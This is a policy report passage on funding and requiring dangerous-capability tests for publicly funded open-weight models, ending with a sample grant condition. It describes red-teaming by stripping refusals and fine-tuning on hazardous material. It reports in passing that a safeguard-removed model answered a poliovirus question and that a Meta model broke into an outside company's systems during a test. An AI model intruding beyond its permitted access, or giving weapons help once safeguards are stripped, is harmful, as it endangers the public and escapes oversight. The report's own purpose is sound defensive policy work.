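Each B is the model's score on a public benchmark, and each β is a weight, estimated from earlier trials, for how much uplift changes with that score. Apart from occasional spot checks, a funder would pay for a new trial only if the predicted uplift passed a set limit. The formula needs results from many comparable trials, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that existing trials often have too few participants or no control group, so for now the prediction would be little better than an informed guess.

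METR proposes about two large trials a year, each covering several models, because adding a model costs little once the participants are in place. It warns that this approach works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which is impossible with open weights.

The trials could still help with publicly funded models, which usually trail the best closed ones. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares an open-weight model with closed ones. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, and it roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. A trial of the best closed models without their safeguards could therefore give a funder an early indication of what a later open model might do.

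### Who could pay

Developers run most tests of leading models themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 tests cited in 75 published safety reports and found that 68% were internal. Some of the outside testers had funding from the developers they helped evaluate. A public funder has at least six ways to pay, which give different people control:

| Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who sees the full results |
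|---|---|---|
| Developer, from a line in the grant | Developer, unless the award says otherwise | Developer, and the funder if the award requires it |
| University, from overheads | University | University and developer |
| Fund held by the funder | Funder or a separate administrator | Funder and developer |
| Government institute | Institute | Institute, and anyone it shares them with |
| Partner testing in kind | Developer and partner, by agreement | Partner and developer |
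| Company-backed fund | The fund's managers | Researchers, and others under the grant's terms |

The simplest arrangement is to include a budget line for testing in the grant, as NIH already allows for data-sharing costs. The developer can then plan around the money from the start. But a developer who chooses the tester will be tempted to choose a lenient one, and a tester who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go elsewhere if they didn't get the top rating.

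A funder could avoid most of this problem by choosing the tester and having the developer pay. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can do this when it orders an expert review of a financial firm. The funder would need to know which testers are qualified, and that isn't yet settled. The AI Office planned a workshop on the question for July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues report that California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state designate qualified evaluators.

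Overheads are the part of a grant that pays for shared costs such as buildings and administration. A university could use them to employ someone who runs question sets for all its projects, much as it supports a biosafety committee. No project would then have to choose between a test and another researcher. But testing would compete for money with the university's other needs, the university would be judging its own projects, and few universities could keep weapons specialists on staff for the occasional model.

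With a separate fund, the funder holds back some money from its AI awards and hires the testers directly. The developer then saves nothing by choosing a cheap test, and the tester doesn't depend on the developer for its next job. However, the funder is also biased because it wants its projects to succeed.

Kalkar and colleagues designed their fund for companies, but it also addresses this problem. A separate administrator would choose the testers and pay them for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found. The developer could object to a tester with a conflict of interest but couldn't choose the replacement. Kalkar and her colleagues belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation, so they have an interest in more of it, but this kind of separation has been tried elsewhere. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US government and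 carmakers and uses committees independent of its sponsors to evaluate projects.

Government institutes already test open models at public expense. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, its parent agency, and published its report on GLM-5.2 in July, 22 days after that model's release. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also published a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released that model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes described the weights as still to come, so their early findings could have reached Moonshot before it published them. A publicly funded team could allow similar time for testing by offering a model on its own servers before releasing the weights.

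An institute has no financial reason to please a developer, and may have access to secret information about weapons. But it chooses which models to test, and all three of these came from leading Chinese companies. Without an agreement, CAISI would have little reason to spend time on Olmo. It already has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to help evaluate AI in federal purchasing. NSF could ask for a similar agreement covering the models it funds.

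The AI Office's contractors are building tests that only the Commission can use, and the Commission could run them on the models it funds. Developers can't train a model to pass a test they haven't seen, so keeping the tests private makes the results more trustworthy. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should pay for AI tests as they pay for measurement standards, and protect the institutes that make the tests from developers' influence.

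Public institutes also buy tests from private evaluators. SecureBio (2026) has contracts with both CAISI and the AI Office, and METR gets a small part of its income from an AI Office contract. These contracts give governments skills they don't have in-house, but procurement is slow. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported the call for bids in May 2025, and FAR.AI announced that it had won in February 2026. A funder that starts looking for a tester when the model is finished will probably be too late.

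In-kind testing costs the grant nothing, and the Swiss federal laboratories probably tested Apertus this way. A laboratory that volunteers is likely to know and care about the subject, but without a contract it can finish late or decline the next model. Developers may avoid pressing a tester that is doing them a favour, and a tester that wants to be invited back may soften its criticism. Funders could reduce testers' costs by giving them computing time, since testers need to run an open model on their own machines or borrowed ones.

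The main company-backed fund is the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs it with money from those companies and several philanthropies. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund began in 2023 with more than $10 million, and its latest 11 grantees share over $5 million. The grants pay for research, such as automated red-teaming for biology and studies of human uplift, and the fund doesn't offer to test models on request.

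The fund's research can still save public projects money. The fund supported the creation of the Virology Capabilities Test, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. The Forum also helped pay for Hong and colleagues' trial, where it had one representative on the advisory board and no authority over the design. Other company programmes are less independent of their funders. For its *Safety Research Grants*, the AI company Thinking Machines itself selects the proposals, which can concern open or closed models, and gives researchers access to models for up to six months.

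Companies would be a poor choice to decide whether a publicly funded model is safe to release. Most of the Forum's founders earn money from closed models that compete with open ones, so they could gain from a finding that an open model is dangerous. They could also prefer lenient tests that make stricter rules seem unnecessary. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that an independent nonprofit choose and pay the testers. Each leading company would give 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. The paper's precedent was the AI Safety Fund, which the independent Meridian Institute used to run. But Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the companies' own forum took over the fund.

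### What 1% or 5% of a project's budget would buy

The estimates above roughly show what OpenEuroLLM, with its €37.4 million budget, and OMAI, with $152 million, could afford. For simplicity, the table counts one euro as one dollar. It uses assumed costs of $15,000 to run question sets on a model and $90,000 for a round of expert probing.

| Share of budget | Amount | What it could buy |
|---|---|---|
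| OpenEuroLLM, 1% | €374,000 | Question sets and expert probing for three models |
| OpenEuroLLM, 5% | €1.87 million | The same, plus a computer-based trial and two outside audits at $600,000 each; or almost one laboratory trial and nothing else |
| OMAI, 1% | $1.52 million | Question sets and expert probing for 14 model families |
| OMAI, 5% | $7.6 million | The same, plus two laboratory trials, with about $2.3 million left for repeats |

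For OpenEuroLLM, 1% would be enough for now, since Prelude probably adds little risk and confirming that doesn't require a laboratory study with novices. For OMAI, 1% would cover nearly three model families a year, but not every release. If Ai2 kept up its early pace of seven releases in five months, it would have about $18,000 for each, enough for question sets and little else. At 5%, it would have about $90,000 for each.

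These percentages look small because the budgets include money from several sources. If the EU covered all the testing, the €1.87 million would take about 9% of its €20.65 million contribution to OpenEuroLLM. For OMAI, the $7.6 million would take about 10% of NSF's $75 million unless NVIDIA shared the cost. Either funder could reasonably ask whether that much testing was worth the research it would displace.

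A fixed percentage is also a poor guide to how much testing a model needs, since a cheap biology model could need several virologists while an expensive translation model might need only question sets. When the award is supercomputer time, a percentage of it can be used to run tests but not to hire an expert, so EuroHPC would have to add cash to EUROPA's award or find a public laboratory willing to help.

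### Small teams and shared testing

Large companies can afford an outside audit, but university teams often can't. Hugging Face reports that academic groups, and even government safety institutes, now run out of money before they reach the limits of their technical ability when testing advanced agents. If a professor had a $500,000 grant to build a small open model, setting aside 5% for testing would provide $25,000, enough for question sets. One round of expert probing would take 18% of the grant, perhaps the salary of the student who was going to build the model. Requiring such probing could limit open AI research to institutions that are already rich.

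Teams don't all need the same tests, and they could share the cost. If a funder made 100 grants of $500,000 and held back 1% of each, it would have $500,000 for testing. It could ask every team to run a free question set on its own machines, then pay experts to probe the five models with the most worrying results. No team would lose more than $5,000. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar sliding scale for companies, so that smaller ones pay less.

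Sharing also reduces the total bill. Hugging Face describes a laboratory, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run much the same test on the same model, because nobody published the detailed results in a form others could use. A funder would need a standard format and a shared store of reports to check safety plans, and these would also prevent much of this duplication. The saving is greater for human trials, whose costs are mostly fixed. At the price of Active Site, which ran the trial with Hong and colleagues, one trial covering four models would cost about $475,000 per model, although it would need more participants to measure each model as precisely.

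Shared testing would also help with the shortage of skilled people. If 20 universities each put a little money for testing in their grants, they would all look for the same few specialists at different times. A central fund could employ a team continuously, which would get better with practice. METR makes this argument for human trials, where it thinks a dedicated team could work faster without losing rigour.

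A mistake in a central team's method could affect every model, so the funder should sometimes pay a second tester to repeat the work. The team could also cause delays when several projects finish at once. Kalkar and colleagues would keep part of their fund in reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the companies paying into the fund nor the original testers could block the reserve's use. A research funder would need a similar reserve, and enough spare staff to meet its own deadline for a decision, because a small team could lose more money if a free test came three months late than it would have spent on buying one.

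## Whether to require testing, and how a condition could be written

Testing most publicly funded models would take only a small share of their budgets, but funders deciding whether to require it also have to weigh how much protection a test would give and how a condition would affect the projects subject to it.

### The case for a condition

Nobody can take back a model's weights after publication. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has argued that developers then lose the power to revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains if people distrust open ones, but groups with no model to sell agree with Amodei on this point. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels, write that open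 weights come with "no undo button". The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president, published a report in 2024 that was broadly favourable to open weights, but NTIA's *Recommendations* warned that restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open model, because removing the capability afterwards may be impossible.

Any useful check therefore has to come before release, when the funder still has influence because it is paying for the work and the weights are private. A funder that has made release a requirement, as the EU did for EUROPA, also shares responsibility for what follows. Galdon Clavell and Magaard make a similar argument about AI in hospitals and welfare offices. The argument for testing would hold even if most tests found nothing alarming, as most probably would. Özcan and colleagues concede that nobody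 had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models by mid-2025, but they think waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

Funders can also require testing of the models they pay for where the law doesn't. The White House framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, and the EU AI Act requires dangerous-capability tests only for models classed as posing systemic risk. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), a Tech Policy Press essay, argues that the government should review open and closed models alike and that Congress should make the reviews mandatory. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got into an outside company's systems during a test. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason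 to test that version any less thoroughly.

A grant condition may also be easier to defend in court than a law, because a developer that accepts a grant agrees to its terms in return for money. NTIA noted that legal limits on publishing weights could face constitutional challenges in the United States, where courts might treat some of them as limits on speech.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection to requiring testing is that publicly funded models trail the best open ones, so publishing another adds little danger. The Apertus team defended its release partly with this argument. In 2024 NTIA also found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting model weights, though it expected the evidence might change.

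The objection is probably right about most of today's funded models, but finding out which ones requires testing. Thinking Machines published its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small after concluding that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company reached this conclusion by testing the models itself, giving four outside organisations early access and comparing the results with those of other open models. A model can also have less general ability than another but more knowledge of a dangerous subject, as the smaller Apertus model does compared with Qwen3.5.

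Open models have also moved closer to the frontier since NTIA wrote its report. The agency wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time it takes open models to match a new ability of the leading closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI put the best open model of June 2026 about six months behind OpenAI. NTIA itself recommended that the government decide which models need testing before their weights are released, and publish the results as far as possible.

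Relying only on marginal risk could also let many small increases in risk add up to a large one that nobody decided to allow, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by researchers from CFG, describes OpenAI's case for releasing its open model gpt-oss as "based on a moving target". NTIA proposed setting a threshold for each risk in advance. A funder can set these thresholds in the award and still compare each new model with existing ones.

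Another objection is that testing an open model is pointless because people will modify it. MacCarthy calls this a common argument and reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus for a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer would have worked. MacCarthy replies to the objection that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, and that this is no reason to omit safeguards.

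That is a fair defence of safeguards, but it doesn't show that a test is useful. The better reply is to test a modified copy. Thinking Machines retrained both Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and ran its weapons and hacking tests again. The retrained copies gave no new help and stayed comparable to existing open models. This doesn't cover everything outsiders might do, such as adding hazardous data or connecting the model to better tools a year later. But it removes the main reason to think the tests are uninformative about the model people will actually misuse.

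Others worry that conditions would burden academics and slow work on an alternative to Chinese models. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI finds that Chinese open-weight models seem to have caught up with their global rivals or pulled ahead. MacCarthy credits the US exemption partly to a campaign by NVIDIA and the Little Tech Association, which defended the value of open models. NVIDIA sells the chips that such models run on and is helping to pay for Olmo. Microsoft argued in an August 2026 letter that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety, because defenders need capable models and outsiders can examine open ones.

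These are good reasons to fund open models, but they are weak grounds for skipping a test that takes a few weeks. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, is very worried about Chinese dominance, and it still wants tests. Its *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes a legal exemption that would let American companies cooperate against theft of their models. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute thinks developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are irregular. A funder's test could therefore do more harm by being unpredictable than by being demanding.

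The burden on academics is a stronger objection. NTIA warned that restricting access to weights would substantially burden open development and should require significant evidence of risk. A condition should therefore require very little of most recipients, such as a professor with one small grant, and reserve the expensive tests for a few.

Some people doubt that funders could judge the results of safety tests. In 2024, NTIA said the US government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks of open models. Public institutes have more experience now, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, takes the government's early analysis of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a sign that reviewing open models is feasible. A research council could hire similar expertise, but it would still have to decide what to do when experts disagree. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological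 weapons, one by the US National Academies and one by RAND. Both reports concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat on its own, but they examined different kinds of models and conveyed very different levels of urgency. The funder therefore needs to settle in advance what kind of finding would stop a release.

The hardest objection to answer is that officials could use a safety condition for political ends. MacCarthy acknowledges that people may doubt whether the Trump administration can be trusted to review models "clinically", and calls the current framework voluntary in name only because uncooperative companies could face export controls. In biology, a vague definition of dangerous research let officials pause tuberculosis projects in 2025. A funder with an equally vague rule could cite safety to delay a model whose answers about history or elections annoyed a minister.

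A funder can make this harder by listing the harms that count, fixing the criteria before the award and requiring written reasons for any refusal. These safeguards would not stop a government willing to rewrite the list, but such a government could also refuse to fund the project, so a narrowly written condition probably adds little to its existing power.

### Options between publishing and withholding

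CFG's main proposal is to add levels of access between publishing a model's weights and keeping them private, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe. Özcan and colleagues expect that most models could still be fully open. If a model exceeds a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer would let only vetted researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank limits access to its medical data. Others could use the model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as chemistry. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any level of openness.

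Thinking Machines describes a similar path for its own models. It could first let a small group use a model through its servers, then open that service to the public and monitor it for misuse. Customers could also retrain the model on the company's machines without receiving the weights. The company would publish the weights only if evidence from the earlier stages supported doing so. It has not yet said what evidence would justify each step or lead it to stop, and it calls its post a framework, not a complete release standard.

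Without such an intermediate option, a funder that decides against release has to write off years of public spending. If a panel had doubts about a funded model, the developer could still give vetted scientists access to it, and they are often the people the grant was meant to help. CFG admits that running the access system takes continuing money and staff. A university team probably couldn't do this alone, but a national supercomputing centre, such as the one that hosts Apertus's training, already manages accounts for outside researchers.

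MacCarthy and Just Security would go further and allow models onto the US market only after they passed a test. That would cover Chinese models, which no Western grant condition can apply to. But a grant condition needs no new law, and a funder could use it to find out whether the tests work before a government imposed them on everyone.

### South Korea's staged funding

South Korea already makes public support for AI models depend on repeated evaluation. The Ministry of Science and ICT launched a programme in June 2025 to build domestic models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The ministry chose five teams, and after each evaluation it drops at least one and gives the others more computing time.

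In January 2026 the ministry dropped two teams. NC AI had a low benchmark score. Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, met the benchmark threshold but failed the ministry's independence test, according to the Korean news site Digital Today. The ministry wanted models that Korean developers had built themselves from the design stage on, and it enforced this as a pass-or-fail rule even against a strong competitor.

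The startup Motif Technologies then joined the programme, but the ministry dropped it in August. The remaining teams, from SK Telecom, Upstage and LG AI Research, each get 1,000 of NVIDIA's B200 chips, which cost about 40 billion won to rent, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026). Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives the results of the August evaluation:

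| Part of the evaluation (maximum points) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International index of general ability (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| Korean government benchmark (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Outside experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| AI startup executives (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Members of the public (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
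| Total (100) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

Safety counted for very little. Two of the eight areas in the government benchmark were "safety" and "social safety". If all eight had equal weight, these two were worth 3.75 points out of 100, and SK Telecom and Upstage could have scored zero on both and still beaten Motif. The weights may not have been equal, since Upstage had the highest raw total on the benchmark but SK Telecom got more points for it. Motif would still have lost with a perfect score on the whole benchmark.

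The outside experts awarded points for development strategy, achievements and wider impact, and had no separate criterion for safety, though Money Today reports that LG got credit for its attention to trustworthy AI. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that the January evaluation also included safety questions in the government benchmark. In both rounds a team could make up for a poor safety score with a good score elsewhere, but it could not make up for breaking the independence rule that way. The evaluation decides who gets more computing time, not whether a team may publish its weights.

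The government's Korea AI Safety Institute could run a stricter test. Its *AI Safety Assessment* lists help with chemical or biological weapons, and the ability to get around human oversight, among the risks it has to consider. 이 (2026) reports in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* that the institute assessed 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026 but published little more than their names and the subjects of the tests. Industry observers suspected that it was reluctant to show how far Korean models, including those in the state programme, lagged behind foreign ones. In June its director promised to publish as much as possible from then on, unless the company objected, so a developer could still keep a bad result private.

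The ministry's dispute with Motif is also useful to anyone writing a condition. Motif had the highest score on the international index but the lowest total. It objected, suspecting that famous brand names had influenced the public's ratings, and asked for the detailed scores. According to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026), the ministry released them the same day, after the other teams agreed, and promised a final decision within 15 days. The deadline was a good idea, but the ministry was reviewing its own evaluation. Its criteria were easier to defend because it had worked them out with the teams beforehand and nobody had objected.

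The ministry adjusts its goals every six months, so it could still make a weapons or hacking test pass-or-fail. It expects to choose two finalists in February 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). A separate 4.7 trillion won programme to build a frontier model is due to start a month later. A pass-or-fail safety test would matter more there, because the ministry could not assume that a model that reached the frontier would add little risk beyond existing models.

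### A sample condition

A funder could attach the following terms to an award for an open language model. The numbers are examples and would need adjusting for other kinds of model.

1. These terms apply to any model that the recipient trains or adapts with this award's money or computing time and plans to publish. One set of tests covers a whole model family if the recipient submits the most capable version.
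2. Within 90 days of the start of the award, the recipient and the funder agree on a test plan. It lists the harms, the tests, the budget and, for each harm, a fixed limit that no published model may exceed. The recipient needs written approval to drop or weaken a test.
3. Before publishing any weights, the recipient makes a copy of the model that no longer refuses requests. It runs the funder's question sets on biology, chemistry and hacking on this copy and sends in the scores. It may then publish at once if training took less than 10^24 operations and every score is more than five percentage points below the best on the funder's reference list of public open-weight models. The funder updates the list every six months.
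4. Any other model needs full testing by an outside tester, whom the funder chooses and pays. The tester receives the weights at least 45 days before the planned release and reports within 30 days. Experts probe the copy that no longer refuses, and the tester trains another copy on hazardous material to see what it can learn.
5. A panel of three decides within 15 days of the report. The funder appoints its members at the start of the award, and none of them may work for the recipient or for the office that promotes the project. If the panel misses its deadline, the recipient may publish, unless the tester has reported that the model exceeds a fixed limit.
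6. The panel must approve publication unless the model exceeds a fixed limit or gives clearly more help with a listed harm than any model on the reference list. In those cases it may delay publication or restrict the model to vetted researchers, and it must give written reasons. The recipient may appeal to a reviewer outside the funder, who decides within 15 days.
7. The recipient publishes the main scores, the tester's name, the panel's decision and the grant number on the model's download page. If the model stays private, the funder publishes the decision. The full report stays confidential.
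8. The funder holds back 5% of the award, or one block of computing time, until the recipient has met these terms for its last planned release. A recipient that publishes without approval loses this and can't apply to the funder again for two years. A bad test result is not a breach, and a model that the panel keeps private counts as delivered.

The third term uses two triggers, training compute and test scores, because each has a different weakness. A developer can estimate compute when it applies for the grant, so the developer and funder know early whether to budget for full testing, but compute is only a rough guide to a model's ability. Test scores are a better guide but aren't available until there is a model to test. The compute level here is a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but a funder could choose any level that separates its large projects from its small ones.

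The fixed limits are the hardest part to write. For weapons, a model might reach the limit by producing instructions that specialists judge complete enough for a trained person to follow. For hacking, it might do so by breaking into a realistic test network without human help. Panel members could still disagree about whether a model had reached either limit, but that question is much narrower than whether the model is safe.

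The terms cover only models built with the funder's resources. In the United States, a rule as broad as the NIH Guidelines could run into the free-speech problem NTIA raised. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a grant condition partly because it controlled what recipients said outside the funded programme. The terms would still be hard to avoid if they applied to any model that used even a small part of the award.

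The sanction can't undo an early release. MacCarthy argues that a government could get companies such as Hugging Face and Amazon to stop hosting a banned model, which would at least keep it away from ordinary users. A research council has no such power, though it could ask the companies to stop.

### Three models under these terms

The table applies the third term to three funded models and compares them with Llama 3.3, which has the highest WMDP score (57.1%) in the Apertus team's table. A real reference list would include newer models and separate scores for each subject.

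| Model | Training operations | WMDP score | What the terms would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | Probably below 10^24 | 49.8% | Question sets only |
| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion | At least 6.3 × 10^24 | 56.7% | Full testing |
| EUROPA's planned model | Probably between 10^24 and 10^25 | None yet | Full testing |

Olmo 3 would pass quickly. A model with 7 billion parameters would need about 24 trillion training tokens to reach 10^24 operations, more than twice what OpenEuroLLM used for Prelude. Olmo 3's WMDP score is more than seven points below Llama 3.3's. Ai2 could run the question sets in about two weeks the first time and faster after that, then publish without waiting for anyone.

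The terms would require too little of some of Ai2's other releases. Ai2's coding agents work over many steps, and a question set can't measure how well an agent could break into a computer. A small agent could pass the knowledge screening and still be useful to an attacker. The funder could add a multi-step hacking test for any model that uses tools, and would also need separate tests for models like Evo 2.

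Apertus 1.5 would need full testing on both grounds, since its training compute is more than six times the limit and its score is within half a point of Llama 3.3's. If the reference list had a much higher top score, only the compute ground would apply. The Swiss team already did much of what the terms require, including testing a copy that does not refuse requests and giving the weights to outside testers. The terms would also have required it to train a copy on hazardous material, let a panel decide on the release and publish Spiez Laboratory's main findings. At the rates in the previous section, the question sets, expert probing and extra training would cost about $150,000, which is less than 1% of what the project's 9 million GPU hours would cost at $2.50 each.

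The extra training is therefore affordable, but it would probably teach the panel little about a model that only matches one from 2024. The requirement would also apply to every update, because the larger Apertus will always exceed the compute level. Better terms would let a developer test an update to a fully tested model with the question sets alone, unless a score rose by more than about three points. Version 1.5 scored 1.8 points higher than 1.0, so it would have qualified if 1.0 had been fully tested.

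Even full safety testing would not have found the factual errors that UNICC found in its Apertus system. These errors matter to the model's users, but they don't justify making the model's release conditional on testing, because an organisation can check for them before it offers a service and withdraw the service if it fails.

These terms would matter most for EUROPA, the project they fit least well. If the model reaches the global frontier, as its sponsors hope, no model on the reference list will be a useful comparison, and the panel will have to rely on the fixed limits. The 30 days allowed for testing would also be too short for a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues. The tester could start a trial with a partly trained copy, or the funder could use results from an earlier trial of closed models of similar ability.

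Making the panel independent would also be difficult. The Commission chose the consortium, promotes the project and enforces the AI Act, so the panel would need members from outside the Commission, perhaps from national security laboratories in several countries. Since the award is computing time, not cash, the AI Office's contractors on weapons and cyberattacks could do part of the testing.

The sanction would be weak too, because Domyn will have used most of its computing time by the time the model is ready and may not want another award. EuroHPC could withhold the hours Domyn needs for fine-tuning, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant, until the tester has reported on the base model. The tester would then see the weights early, while Domyn still needed computing time from EuroHPC.
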